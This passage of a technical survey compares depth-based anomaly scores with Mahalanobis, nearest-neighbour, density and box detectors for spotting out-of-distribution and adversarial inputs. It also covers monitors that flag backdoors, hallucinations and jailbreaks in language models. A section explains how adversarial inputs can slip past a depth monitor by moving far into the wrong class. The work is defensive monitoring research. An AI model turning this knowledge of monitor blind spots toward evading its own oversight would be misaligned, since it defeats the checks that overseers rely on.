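5. Take the inner product of the resulting curve with the average training curve, and flag the image if the result is low.

In the main experiment, the normal images came from ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The OOD images came from iNaturalist (nature photographs), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures. Dadalto and colleagues compared their detector with twelve others on five networks. They report AUROC and the share of OOD images caught when a detector flags 5% of normal ones. The table gives averages over the four OOD datasets, and the best rival can differ between the two measures.

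| Network | Trajectory: AUROC | Best rival: AUROC | Trajectory: OOD caught | Best rival: OOD caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 93.0% | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| BiT-S-101 | 90.0% | 85.3% | 63.1% | 47.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.2% | 89.4% | 69.2% | 60.1% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 87.8% | 82.2% | 50.3% | 30.2% |
| ViT-B-16 | 86.8% | 88.2% | 44.7% | 58.8% |

The detector beat its rivals on all four convolutional networks but lost on ViT-B-16, the only transformer. When Dadalto and colleagues replaced the projections with Mahalanobis distances on the transformer, the detector's AUROC rose to 88.8%, slightly above the best rival's, but it still caught a smaller share of OOD images, at 56.1%.

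On a smaller ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the curve had only four points. The detector's AUROC averaged 96.8% over seven OOD datasets, compared with 94.4% for the best rival. It did especially well on images of house numbers, scoring 99.0% against 94.9% for a nearest-neighbour detector. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10, it scored slightly lower than the nearest-neighbour detector, 89.4% against 89.8%.

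The final score is an inner product with a fixed reference curve. It isn't a depth, because it keeps rising as an input's curve moves further in the reference direction, whereas a depth would fall. If the average training curve is (0.5, 0.5), that curve scores 0.5, but (1, 1) scores 1, which rates it as more normal than the average itself. The score can also miss odd shapes, since (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.5, the same as the average.

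Dadalto and colleagues used halfspace depth only in a side check. They found that the mean activation of a class was deeper than the activation of any training image in the class, and concluded that the mean represents the class well. This is weak evidence, because nearly all points in a high-dimensional cloud have a halfspace depth close to 0. The centre of a ring would also be deeper than every point on the ring, even though no data lies there.

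One further comparison, on DenseNet-121, tests whether the shape of the trajectory matters:

| Method | AUROC | OOD caught |
|---|---|---|
| Projection score of the penultimate layer alone | 90.5% | 65.3% |
| Inner product of the whole curve | 92.4% | 68.6% |
| Ordinary distance from the average curve | 86.9% | 60.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance from the average curve | 80.1% | 40.3% |

A single layer gave most of the performance, and using the whole curve added about two points. Mahalanobis distance, the only method in the table that responds to broken correlations, did worst. This may be because OOD images mostly had lower scores than normal ones. A weighted sum flags only low scores, while a distance also penalises unusually high ones. Depth would have the same disadvantage. Dadalto and colleagues suggest instead that general-purpose methods fail here because they don't capture the sequential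 dependence between layers, but Mahalanobis distance does capture correlations, so the first explanation seems at least as likely. The study supports combining layers, but gives little support to depth or to the idea that oddly shaped curves reveal OOD images.

The detector is cheap on convolutional networks, where it increased running time by 15% to 61%. On the transformer it more than doubled it.

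### Combining layer scores for text

The experiment behind the 99% AUROC comes closer to testing depth on trajectories. In *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, Maxime Darrin and colleagues scored each text at every layer with cosine similarity, Mahalanobis distance or IRW depth. They then compared the resulting trajectory with those of the training texts, using one of five methods: the same three measures, the local outlier factor, or the isolation forest, which measures how many random splits it takes to separate a point from the rest. Of the five, only IRW depth is defined as a depth, although Mahalanobis distance can be converted into one.

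The average AUROC on the MILTOOD-C benchmark was as follows:

| How the layers are combined | Cosine scores | Mahalanobis scores | IRW scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 92% | 92% | 66% |
| Plain average of the scores | 93% | 74% | 84% |
| IRW depth | 99% | 81% | 82% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 93% | 90% | 81% |
| Cosine similarity | 98% | 88% | 89% |
| Isolation forest | 94% | 94% | 89% |
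| Local outlier factor | 93% | 87% | 82% |

IRW depth is the best way to combine cosine scores, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. But cosine similarity does nearly as well, with 4%, so the low rate is due more to the cosine scores than to depth. Combining the layers by IRW depth is much worse than using the last layer alone with Mahalanobis scores, and slightly worse than a plain average with IRW scores. Darrin and colleagues consider the isolation forest the most versatile method, with an average of 92% over the three kinds of scores, compared with 87% for IRW depth.

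The problem with keeping the worst-fitting class, described earlier, may explain part of this pattern. That problem can affect Mahalanobis and IRW scores, which give each text one trajectory per class, but not cosine scores, which compare each text with the whole training set.

The 99% is also harder to interpret because the printed formula for the cosine scores finds the most similar training text, which for a training text is the text itself. If the code followed this formula, every reference trajectory would consist of perfect similarities, and every new text would have an IRW depth of 0. The code must therefore have differed, perhaps by leaving each text out of its own comparison.

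As with images, there is little sign that broken correlations between layers matter. Mahalanobis distance would detect them, but using it to combine the cosine scores worked no better than averaging the scores. Plain IRW depth did best, even though it can miss broken correlations, as the two-layer example showed.

### Modelling the steps between layers

A different approach models how inputs move from one layer to the next. *Joint Distribution across Representation Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) divides the activations at each layer into clusters by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions. It then counts how often training inputs move from each cluster at one layer to each cluster at the next. A new input's score is the joint probability of its activations, summed over all possible sequences of clusters.

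Suppose training inputs in cluster A at one layer always move to cluster C at the next, and those in cluster B to cluster D. An input that moves from A to D fits well at both layers, but that step never occurs in the training data, so its probability is very low. Unlike the curve depths above, this score depends on which layers are adjacent. It also handles several clusters per layer, which most depth functions do not. However, it assumes Gaussian clusters and requires choosing the number of clusters, either by hand or automatically.

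On image classifiers, the method had the best AUROC in 30 of 35 comparisons with five other detectors. Fifteen of the 35 comparisons used artificial noise as the OOD inputs, and several detectors scored close to 100% on these. In the 20 comparisons that used real images, the method was best in 16. Xu and colleagues compared the full method with single layers, but not with a version that combined the same clusters without the transition probabilities, so it is unclear how much the path itself contributed.

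### Trajectory monitors for language models

In a language model, a trajectory can follow one token through the layers or follow an answer from token to token. Several monitors from 2025 and 2026 use one of these two kinds of trajectory, mostly to detect hallucinations (fluent but false statements) or attacks. None of the monitors described here appears to use a depth function.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method closest to a depth monitor. For the last token of the prompt, the method computes the change in activation from each layer to the next. It measures how unusual each change is with a simplified Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each coordinate but ignores correlations between coordinates. It then combines the layers' distances into one score using an estimate of their covariance. The paper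 reports that the clearest anomalies appear in coordinates that normally vary little, where unwhitened IRW depth is weakest. Signs of a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in the model, appeared in the middle layers of Llama-3 but in the late layers of Gemma-2, so monitoring a single layer could miss them.

A depth function could replace the second step. If the layers' distances were roughly normally distributed, affine-invariant IRW depth would rank inputs the same way as Mahalanobis distance. It could therefore help only if the distances were clearly skewed or otherwise irregular.

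Unlike depth, other monitors that track changes across layers need training examples of the errors they detect. *ICR Probe* (2025) measures how much different parts of the network contribute to the update at each layer, and passes these measurements to a trained classifier. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) combines the changes between adjacent layers using learned weights. Both aim to detect hallucinations. Training lets such methods learn which changes matter, but ties them to the kind of error in their training examples.

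*TrajGuard* (2026) follows activations from token to token instead, to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to produce content it should refuse. As the model writes, TrajGuard checks whether the activations drift towards a region typical of malicious prompts. It describes the benign and malicious regions by their means and covariances, so it also requires examples of malicious prompts. *D-Score* (2026) counts how many directions a text's activations spread across to a similar degree, on the theory that the activations of hallucinated text spread across more of them. It needs neither a trained classifier nor repeated answers.

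Curve depths would be hard to apply to token trajectories because answers differ in length and the 50th token of one answer has no natural counterpart in another. Band depth would probably fall to 0 over hundreds of tokens. Integrated depth averages over tokens, so it would dilute a short harmful passage. If normal tokens have an average depth of 0.25 and 20 tokens out of 1,000 have a depth of 0, the average falls by only 0.005.

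Activations may also add less to a detector than their results alone suggest. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first built a strong detector of wrong answers from information in the model's output, then added its activations. The AUROC rose by about 0.4 points on open-ended questions and 3.9 points on multiple-choice questions. Detecting errors differs from detecting OOD inputs, but the same test would show whether a trajectory monitor adds enough to justify using it.

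## How does depth compare with density and distance detectors?

Depth has no clear overall advantage over density and distance detectors. It takes far less computation than an exact nearest-neighbour search but usually more than Mahalanobis distance. It doesn't require a covariance matrix, whose estimate can be very inaccurate when data are scarce, but simple corrections to the matrix also solve that problem. Researchers have rarely compared depth with these detectors on the same activations, and the results were mixed. Several recent studies omit depth from their main results tables.

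### Mahalanobis distance and its repairs

The usual Mahalanobis detector for classifiers assumes that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with a different mean for each class but the same covariance. It stores the class means and the shared covariance matrix, and scores an input by its distance to the nearest class mean. *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* (2022) describes the method as a reasonable approximation to estimating the full density, which is intractable in high dimensions.

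Real activations often break these assumptions. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examined an image classifier called SwinV2-B. The lengths of its activations varied widely, both within and between classes, whereas Gaussian activations would have nearly constant length within a class. Longer activations got larger distances whether or not the image was normal, so OOD images with short activations passed as normal. Single-colour images, which tend to produce short activations, are one example.

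Müller and Hein's solution is to divide every activation by its length before computing the means and the covariance. They measure the miss rate, which is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal images. Across 44 networks trained on ImageNet, normalising the lengths reduced the average miss rate from 42.5% to 34.9%, with improvements in all but three networks. In another test with 17 kinds of artificial noise, the plain version missed at least a tenth of the images for 5, 10 or 14 kinds, depending on the network, while the normalised version missed less than a tenth for every kind.

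In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) make this correction adjustable by replacing each activation z with z/|z|^β. Setting β = 0 changes nothing, and β = 1 gives every activation length 1. They choose β using normal data alone. On 12 vision transformers, the average miss rate was 37.2% with β = 0, 36.0% with β = 1 and 35.3% with the chosen value. The gain is small, and the best β differed greatly between networks and between OOD datasets.

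Other refinements change the score itself. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) subtracts from the score the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. This removes much of the contribution from directions in which normal and OOD inputs vary alike. *MahaVar* (2026) uses the variance of an input's distances to all the class means. This variance is large for a normal input, which lies close to one mean and far from the others.

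None of these changes lets a class have several clusters, and a Mahalanobis detector can still fail badly on particular inputs. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) applied one to recordings of brain activity. On several kinds of altered recording, it did better than detectors based on the network's predictions, but its AUROC fell to 25% in one test where a filter removed the low frequencies. This may be because removing part of the signal moves the activations closer to a class mean. If so, IRW depth would fail in the same way, because it also gives its highest scores near the centre.

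### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour detector assumes only that normal inputs lie close to other normal inputs. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Divide each reference activation by its length and store the result.
2. For each stored activation, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set.
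3. Set the threshold so that a chosen share of these distances, such as 1%, exceeds it.
4. Flag a new input if its distance to its k-th nearest stored activation is above the threshold.

Nearest-neighbour distance works for rings, crescents and separate clusters, which halfspace and IRW depth handle poorly. However, the detector has to store the whole reference set, and a single threshold doesn't suit dense and sparse regions equally well. Rare kinds of normal input have distant neighbours, so they cause false alarms.

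Bad reference data are also more dangerous for k-nearest-neighbor distance than for depth. With k = 1, one abusive message in a reference set of a million can let every similar message through. Raising k to 50 gives protection until the reference set contains 50 such messages. In IRW depth, one such message changes each tail share by only a millionth.

Nearest-neighbour distances don't solve the problem of tightly bunched anomalies described in the section on text. In the 768-dimensional example there, two normal activations are typically 39.2 apart, while an anomaly is typically 38.6 from a normal activation. A detector that uses these distances without normalising the activations' lengths will therefore rate the anomalies as slightly more normal than the normal inputs.

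A detector may identify unusual inputs accurately but be a poor guide to a classifier's errors. Rainey and colleagues trained classifiers on simulated radar images with heavy added noise. They examined four closely, using thresholds meant to flag 1% of images like those in training. With k = 1, the detector flagged between 48% and 92% of simulated images without the added noise, yet the classifiers labelled most of these correctly. It flagged only 16% to 32% of real radar images from similar angles, on which the classifiers were less accurate. A depth monitor also measures how unusual an activation is, so its flags could be a poor guide to errors too.

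### Density models

A kernel density estimate places a small bump, usually Gaussian, on every reference activation and adds up the heights of the bumps at the new point. Given enough data, it can fit a distribution of any shape. Its main setting is the width of the bumps.

In hundreds of dimensions, the sum depends almost entirely on the distance to the nearest neighbour. Suppose 10,000 reference activations form a standard normal cloud in 768 dimensions, and each bump has a standard deviation of 1. The nearest reference activation then typically contributes more than a hundred times as much to the density at a new point as the second nearest. Wider bumps include more neighbours but blur the shape the method is supposed to follow.

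A normalising flow is a neural network that learns an invertible map f from the data to a standard normal distribution. The density of a point x follows from

log p(x) = log φ(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where φ is the standard normal density and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x. The second term accounts for how much the map stretches or compresses space around x. A flow stores only its own weights, however large the reference set, but someone has to design and train it.

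An input can have high density and still be atypical. For example, a Gaussian in hundreds of dimensions is densest at its mean, but almost no points fall near it. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that deep generative models can assign high likelihoods to structurally simple out-of-distribution inputs. That evidence comes from image models, and a normalizing flow fitted to activations might behave differently.

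A mixture of Gaussians is simpler than a flow and more flexible than one Gaussian per class. But Müller and Hein report that attempts to add such mixtures to already trained ImageNet classifiers have so far failed.

### Ranges and boxes

The simplest monitors check each number in an activation separately. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) records the range in which each neuron's output normally falls, for example between its 1st and 99th percentiles. The anomaly score is the number of neurons whose outputs fall outside their ranges.

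*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) divides each class into clusters and draws a box around each cluster, using the smallest and largest value of every coordinate. The method compares a new input with the best-fitting box of its predicted class. The score is either the number of coordinates that fall outside that box or the total distance by which they fall outside it. With 5,000 training images per class, the paper's rule gives 70 boxes per class. Having several boxes lets the monitor handle several clusters, which a single range per neuron can't do.

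Ranges and boxes check each coordinate separately, so they miss unusual combinations of individually ordinary values. In the earlier two-layer example, a single box would accept the anomaly because its score at each layer was unremarkable.

Boxes detect one kind of anomaly that depth misses, a large shift in a single coordinate. Suppose a box covers 10,000 activations from a standard normal cloud in 768 dimensions, and an otherwise normal activation has one coordinate shifted by ten standard deviations. About 86% of new normal activations fall inside the box, while the shifted coordinate lies about six standard deviations outside it, so the total distance outside the box clearly reveals the shift. Counting the neurons that are out of range would not reveal it, because with ranges from the 1st to the 99th percentile, a normal activation already has about 15 such neurons, give or take 4, and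 the shift adds only one.

Depth detects a small change spread over all coordinates better than a count of out-of-range neurons does. If every coordinate of the anomalies has a standard deviation of 1.05 instead of 1, the count gives an AUROC of about 81%, while IRW depth with 10,000 directions reaches 90%.

### What each score costs

With K stored directions, IRW depth and halfspace-mass depth each take about K × d multiplications per d-dimensional activation. Mahalanobis distance takes about d², and an exact nearest-neighbour search over n reference activations takes n × d. The table uses K = 10,000, n = 1,000,000 and four bytes per stored number. Its figures for memory and fitting are for d = 4,096.

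| Detector | Multiplications, d = 768 | Multiplications, d = 4,096 | Memory | Multiplications to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRW depth | 7.7 million | 41 million | 40 GB | 4 × 10¹³ |
| Halfspace-mass depth | 7.7 million | 41 million | 0.16 GB | 10⁹ |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.59 million | 17 million | 0.07 GB | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Exact nearest neighbours | 768 million | 4.1 billion | 16 GB | none |
| Kernel density | 768 million | 4.1 billion | 16 GB | none |
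| Normalising flow | at least one per weight | at least one per weight | its weights | a training run |
| One range per neuron | none, only comparisons | none, only comparisons | 33 kB | none, only comparisons |

Depth takes fewer multiplications than Mahalanobis distance only when K, the number of directions, is smaller than d, the dimension. With 10,000 directions, depth takes 13 times as many multiplications at d = 768 and 2.4 times as many at d = 4,096. Factoring the inverse covariance into two triangular matrices, a standard trick, halves the multiplications for Mahalanobis distance, so K would then have to be below d/2.

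With 1,000 directions at d = 4,096, depth would take a quarter of the computation listed for Mahalanobis distance in the table. But for standard normal data of that dimension, the error from sampling so few directions would be 2.6 times the natural spread of scores among ordinary points, which would hide faint anomalies.

A typical language model with seven billion parameters has activations of 4,096 numbers and uses about seven billion multiplications per token. Scoring one activation by depth adds 0.6% to this, Mahalanobis distance adds 0.2%, and an exact nearest-neighbour search adds 59%. If a monitor scored every token at each of 32 layers, depth would add 19% and Mahalanobis distance 8%, while the nearest-neighbour search would take 19 times as much computation as the model. An approximate search would be much faster but would sometimes miss the true neighbours. If a monitor scores only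 the last token of a long prompt, any of these methods adds little to the total computation.

Memory is a bigger problem for IRW depth. The 40 GB in the table comes from storing a sorted list of a million projections for each of the 10,000 directions, while the model's weights take only about 14 GB at two bytes each. Replacing each list with 1,000 evenly spaced quantiles would reduce the total to about 0.2 GB, with little loss of accuracy except for very small tail probabilities. Halfspace-mass depth doesn't need the lists.

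Fitting a detector takes little computation compared with collecting the reference activations. Collecting a million activations means processing at least a million tokens, which takes about 7 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, and even fitting IRW depth adds less than 1% to that. Colombo and colleagues wanted to avoid inverting the covariance matrix, but at d = 4,096 one inversion takes only about 7 × 10¹⁰ multiplications, as many as the model needs for ten tokens. Hassan and colleagues nevertheless omit Mahalanobis distance from their results partly because of the computation this inversion requires.

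Affine-invariant IRW depth takes no more computation to run than the plain version, because the operator can transform the stored directions in advance. However, fitting it requires a covariance matrix.

### Is the covariance matrix really a problem?

The stronger argument for depth is that a covariance matrix estimated from too few activations is unreliable. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) tested this in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, using 768-dimensional RoBERTa activations from chatbot requests. They trained a classifier on five examples of each kind of request and estimated the covariance from the same 60 texts. The AUROC was 85.0%, and it rose to 98.9% when they kept the classifier but estimated the covariance from 30,000 texts. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but the poor covariance estimate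 hid it. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 texts.

An operator with few examples doesn't have 30,000 texts, so Talur and colleagues also tried correcting the matrix. Shrinkage replaces the estimated covariance Σ with

(1 − α) Σ + α (T/d) I,

where T is the sum of the variances of all coordinates, I is the identity matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1, here 0.1. This mixes the estimate with a matrix that treats all directions alike. No direction can then have less than a tenth of the average variance, so the inverse exists and no single direction can dominate the distance. A cruder correction keeps only the variance of each coordinate and ignores all correlations. The AUROCs were as follows:

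| Dataset | Texts used for the covariance | Uncorrected | Shrinkage | Variances only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad classes | 15 | 71.4% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6% | 90.2% | 90.5% |
| ROSTD, all classes | 60 | 85.1% | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| CLINC150 | 1,500 | 96.1% | 96.1% | 95.7% |

In the most extreme case, with 15 texts, shrinkage also reduced the false-alarm rate at 95% detection from 66% to 16%. One extra line of code therefore largely fixes the problem that depth avoids. The user doesn't have to choose α, because *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) uses a formula by Ledoit and Wolf that calculates it from the data. In Talur and colleagues' tests, this formula did about as well as the fixed value.

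Simulations can make the problem look worse. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) drew two classes of 1,000 points each from Gaussian distributions in 2,000 dimensions, with anomalies centred eight standard deviations from the nearer class. With a shared covariance matrix, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 50%, no better than guessing. The total number of points equalled the number of dimensions, which is close to the worst case for inverting a covariance matrix. But having only 750 texts for 768 dimensions did little harm in CLINC150, perhaps because real activations vary mostly in a limited number of directions.

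IRW depth with 10,000 directions would have an AUROC of about 73% on these simulated data if it scored each class separately, according to the approximation in the section on high dimensions. Plain distance from the class mean would reach about 76% with 2,000 multiplications per class. Depth's advantage over Mahalanobis distance would therefore come from not estimating a covariance matrix, which plain distance also avoids.

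### The price of ignoring covariance

In these simulated data every coordinate had the same variance, so ignoring covariance did no harm. Real activations are different. Maciejewski and colleagues compared several distances on the same activations from two image classifiers, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100. The table gives the AUROC for each pair of normal and OOD datasets:

| Distance from the class mean | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 |
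|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.0% | 87.4% | 75.2% | 73.3% |
| Coordinates rescaled | 86.6% | 86.3% | 85.9% | 69.8% |
| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | 91.1% | 78.2% | 81.8% | 65.7% |
| Mahalanobis, one covariance per class | 89.3% | 85.9% | 81.3% | 69.4% |

Plain distance was best in three of the four cases, but in the third column it scored more than ten points below the rescaled version. Unwhitened IRW depth would probably do well and badly in mostly the same cases, because it usually ranks points roughly by plain distance.

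Whether to emphasise the directions in which normal activations vary little depends on the network. Janiak and colleagues recalculated the Mahalanobis distance using only some of the directions. For one vision transformer, most of the detection came from the directions with the least variance, which plain distance and IRW depth largely ignore. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance* found the opposite when comparing CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10. Only the 120 directions with the most variance separated the two datasets, and the rest blurred the difference. *ReMaD* (2026) deletes the low-variance directions before computing the distance, which removes noise in the CIFAR comparison but would discard most of the evidence for the vision transformer. An operator without examples of anomalies can't easily tell which case applies.

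### Accuracy on the same activations

A fair comparison of two scores must use the same activations, and few such comparisons include depth. In both text experiments described earlier, Mahalanobis distance did better than IRW depth on the last layer. Each score did better in one of the experiments when layers were averaged.

The later of the two, *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, also compares depth with a nearest-neighbour method, which it calls a cosine score. This score ranks texts exactly as a normalised nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 does, because the squared distance between vectors of length 1 equals 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine score beat IRW depth by a wide margin, although the possible error in how the study combined depths across classes may account for part of the gap. On images, lens depth with Fermat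 distance was one point better than nearest neighbours in a single comparison.

Yahiaoui and colleagues' results show why the choice of activations matters so much. They used networks from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for image classifiers. It separates "near" OOD images, which resemble the training images in subject, from "far" ones such as digits and textures. The first four rows below use only the last hidden layer:

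| Detector | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.7% | 84.2% | 69.4% | 58.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 92.2% | 89.8% | 82.9% | 80.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.0% | 90.6% | 82.4% | 80.2% |
| Boxes | 92.5% | 90.0% | 83.5% | 79.6% |
| Boxes, with convolutional layers added | 94.5% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

When boxes, nearest neighbours and relative Mahalanobis distance use the same layer, they perform within about a point of one another. Boxes clearly lead on far OOD images because they use additional layers, but those layers made near OOD detection on CIFAR-100 slightly worse. TRUSTED's lead in 2022 also depended on using more layers than the methods it was compared with.

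Even the way a network summarises a single layer can matter more than the score. Convolutional networks usually average each feature over all positions in the image. Hassan and colleagues replaced this average with the maximum and kept the same score, which was based on the classifier's output. The miss rate fell from 35.6% to 18.2% on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but rose from 28.3% to 29.2% on MobileNet-v2, another convolutional network.

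Rankings also change with the type of network. On far OOD images for ImageNet, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 90.2% with a ResNet-50, compared with 74.3% for Mahalanobis distance. With the transformer ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis distance did better, at 92.6% compared with 90.8% for nearest neighbours. A result for depth on one network would therefore be weak evidence of its rank on another.

### Where depth is missing

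Mahalanobis distance is the only depth function in the main results tables of the 2025 and 2026 studies by Müller and Hein, Janiak and colleagues, Yahiaoui and colleagues, and Hassan and colleagues. Together, these tables cover more than 50 image classifiers and most of the widely used detectors for already trained networks.

Hinkamp and colleagues compared RangeAD with 18 other methods on 12 tabular datasets, but again included no depth function. The method closest to depth was LODA, which also scores points along random projections but estimates a density on each one instead of the share of points in the tail. RangeAD had the highest average AUROC, at least 79% compared with 76% for the next best method. But RangeAD used the activations of a trained classifier, while the other methods apparently worked on the data directly, so the result doesn't show that ranges are a better score than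 the alternatives.

Adding IRW depth to one of these benchmarks would be easy, since it needs only stored activations and random directions. The most informative test would compare it with plain distance from the class mean and Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage, all on the same layer. If plain distance matched IRW depth, a subtraction and a sum of squares could replace 10,000 projections.

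## Does depth detect adversarial inputs?

Depth can detect many adversarial inputs if the attacker targets the classifier but not the monitor. In the main test on text, the LAROUSSE detector had an average AUROC of 92.0% on one encoder and 93.4% on another, compared with about 90% for the best version of Mahalanobis distance. However, at a threshold that caught 90% of attacks, it also flagged about 30% of normal texts. On images, a depth detector called HAMPER reportedly outperformed the best competing method by 13% to 23%, but it was trained on examples of attacks. Depth alone can miss an attack that moves an input well inside the wrong class.

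### Why a small change can lower depth

An adversarial change can be tiny in every pixel and still move the activations a long way, because the tiny changes add up. For example, a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and a neuron might sum these numbers with weights of +1 or −1. Changing each number by 8/255 is hard to see. If the signs of the changes are random, the neuron's output typically shifts by about 1.7. If the attacker gives each change the same sign as its weight, the output shifts by 96. Later layers can amplify the shift further.

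To change the label, the attack has to move the activation across the boundary between two classes. How far it goes beyond the boundary determines whether depth can detect it. Suppose the activations of classes A and B form standard normal clouds in 768 dimensions, with centres 20 units apart. An attack takes members of class A and moves them straight towards class B, and the detector computes their depth in class B, the predicted class. With unlimited random directions, depth ranks the activations by their distance from B's centre, which gives these results:

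| Where the attack stops | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Just past the boundary | 96% |
| Halfway from the boundary to B's centre | 67% |
| Level with B's centre | 49% |
| 10 units beyond B's centre | 96% |

An attacker can therefore evade a depth monitor without knowing that it exists, by aiming for a confident wrong answer. Common attacks on images differ in how confident their wrong answers tend to be. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so its results should lie near the boundary. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps that each increase the classifier's error, within a fixed limit on the total change, and can end up far inside the wrong class.

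Feature squeezing, a different kind of detector, shows a similar pattern. It simplifies an image, for example by reducing the number of colour levels, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) note in *MEAD* that researchers generally validate detectors against a single known attack strategy, and they propose testing against several at once. In their results, the AUROC of feature squeezing against PGD attacks rose from 59.2% to 87.9% as the limit on the total change to the image increased from 5 to 20, then fell to 72.3% at a limit of 40. The fall may occur because a strong attack pushes the image so far into the wrong class that simplifying it no longer changes the label.

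### HAMPER: learning from depth on images

*A Halfspace-Mass Depth-Based Method for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Picot, Granese and colleagues, 2023) introduced HAMPER, a supervised method that uses the halfspace-mass depth described earlier to detect attacks on image classifiers. Supervised methods are given attacks during training, while unsupervised methods learn only from clean samples (McGill University, *PhD defence of Marine Picot*, 2023).

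Picot and colleagues tested HAMPER on four datasets and report that it consistently did better than existing detectors. On three of them, its gains over the best rival were as follows:

| Dataset | Gain in AUROC | Reduction in false alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 13.1% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.6% | 25.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.6% | 49.0% |

If these figures are percentage points, the best competing method had an AUROC of at most 86.9% on SVHN, 85.4% on CIFAR-10 and 77.4% on CIFAR-100, because AUROC cannot exceed 100%. On CIFAR-100, it must also have flagged at least 49% of normal images. HAMPER's large lead is therefore partly due to the poor performance of the other methods.

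Picot's public code for the method, *HAMPER*, includes the output of one test on CIFAR-10. The attack, apparently a form of PGD, had a size limit of 0.03125, close to the 8/255 in the example above. The "attack-aware" version of HAMPER separated normal from adversarial images perfectly, with an AUROC of 100% and no false alarms when detecting 95% of adversarial images. Normal images scored 0.979 on average and adversarial images 0.015.

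These scores are probably the output of a classifier that HAMPER trains on depth values, not the depths themselves. Halfspace-mass depth rarely falls as low as 0.015, since its minimum for a symmetric cloud is 1/2. The classifier can learn any pattern that separates attacks from normal images, including an unusually high depth. HAMPER's success therefore shows that depth values contain information about attacks, but not that attacks always have low depth. An operator who flags only low depths can't expect the same results.

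A supervised detector may fail on attacks unlike those in its training data. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (2024) compares detectors that were each trained on attacks built with a single loss function, the quantity that an attack tries to increase. One detector caught 0% of the adversarial images from a PGD attack that used a different loss function. Combining the detectors gave more consistent results. These detectors didn't use depth, but HAMPER's training could also cause it to miss unfamiliar attacks.

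### LAROUSSE: depth without example attacks

LAROUSSE is an unsupervised method that flags a text if its last-layer activation has a low halfspace-mass depth relative to those of the training texts in the predicted class. To test it, Colombo and colleagues built a benchmark called STAKEOUT from nine attacks on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Each classifier was trained on SST-2 or IMDB, the film-review datasets used in the OOD experiments, or on AG News, which contains news articles sorted by topic. The classifiers correctly labelled between 91.9% and 94.7% of ordinary texts.

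Changing even one letter of a text is visible, so each STAKEOUT attack looks for a text that closely resembles the original but gets a different label. Some attacks swap, delete or replace characters, while others replace words, for example with synonyms. Finding one adversarial text took an average of 800 attempts.

For each test, Colombo and colleagues drew two separate sets of texts. They attacked the first set and kept only the successful attacks, and used the second set as clean texts. They repeated this with ten random seeds and compared LAROUSSE with two other methods. The first was Mahalanobis distance from the predicted class. The second used GPT-2, an early language model, to measure how improbable the wording of each text was. The average results over all datasets and attacks were as follows, with false alarms measured at 90% detection instead of the usual 95%:

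| Score | BERT: AUROC | BERT: false alarms | RoBERTa: AUROC | RoBERTa: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspace-mass depth, last layer (LAROUSSE) | 92.0% | 32.1% | 93.4% | 29.0% |
| Halfspace-mass depth, logits | 91.9% | 35.8% | 92.8% | 32.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 88.8% | 49.7% | 89.9% | 44.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance, logits | 90.1% | 32.3% | 90.0% | 31.9% |
| GPT-2 | 76.1% | 58.4% | 77.7% | 56.0% |

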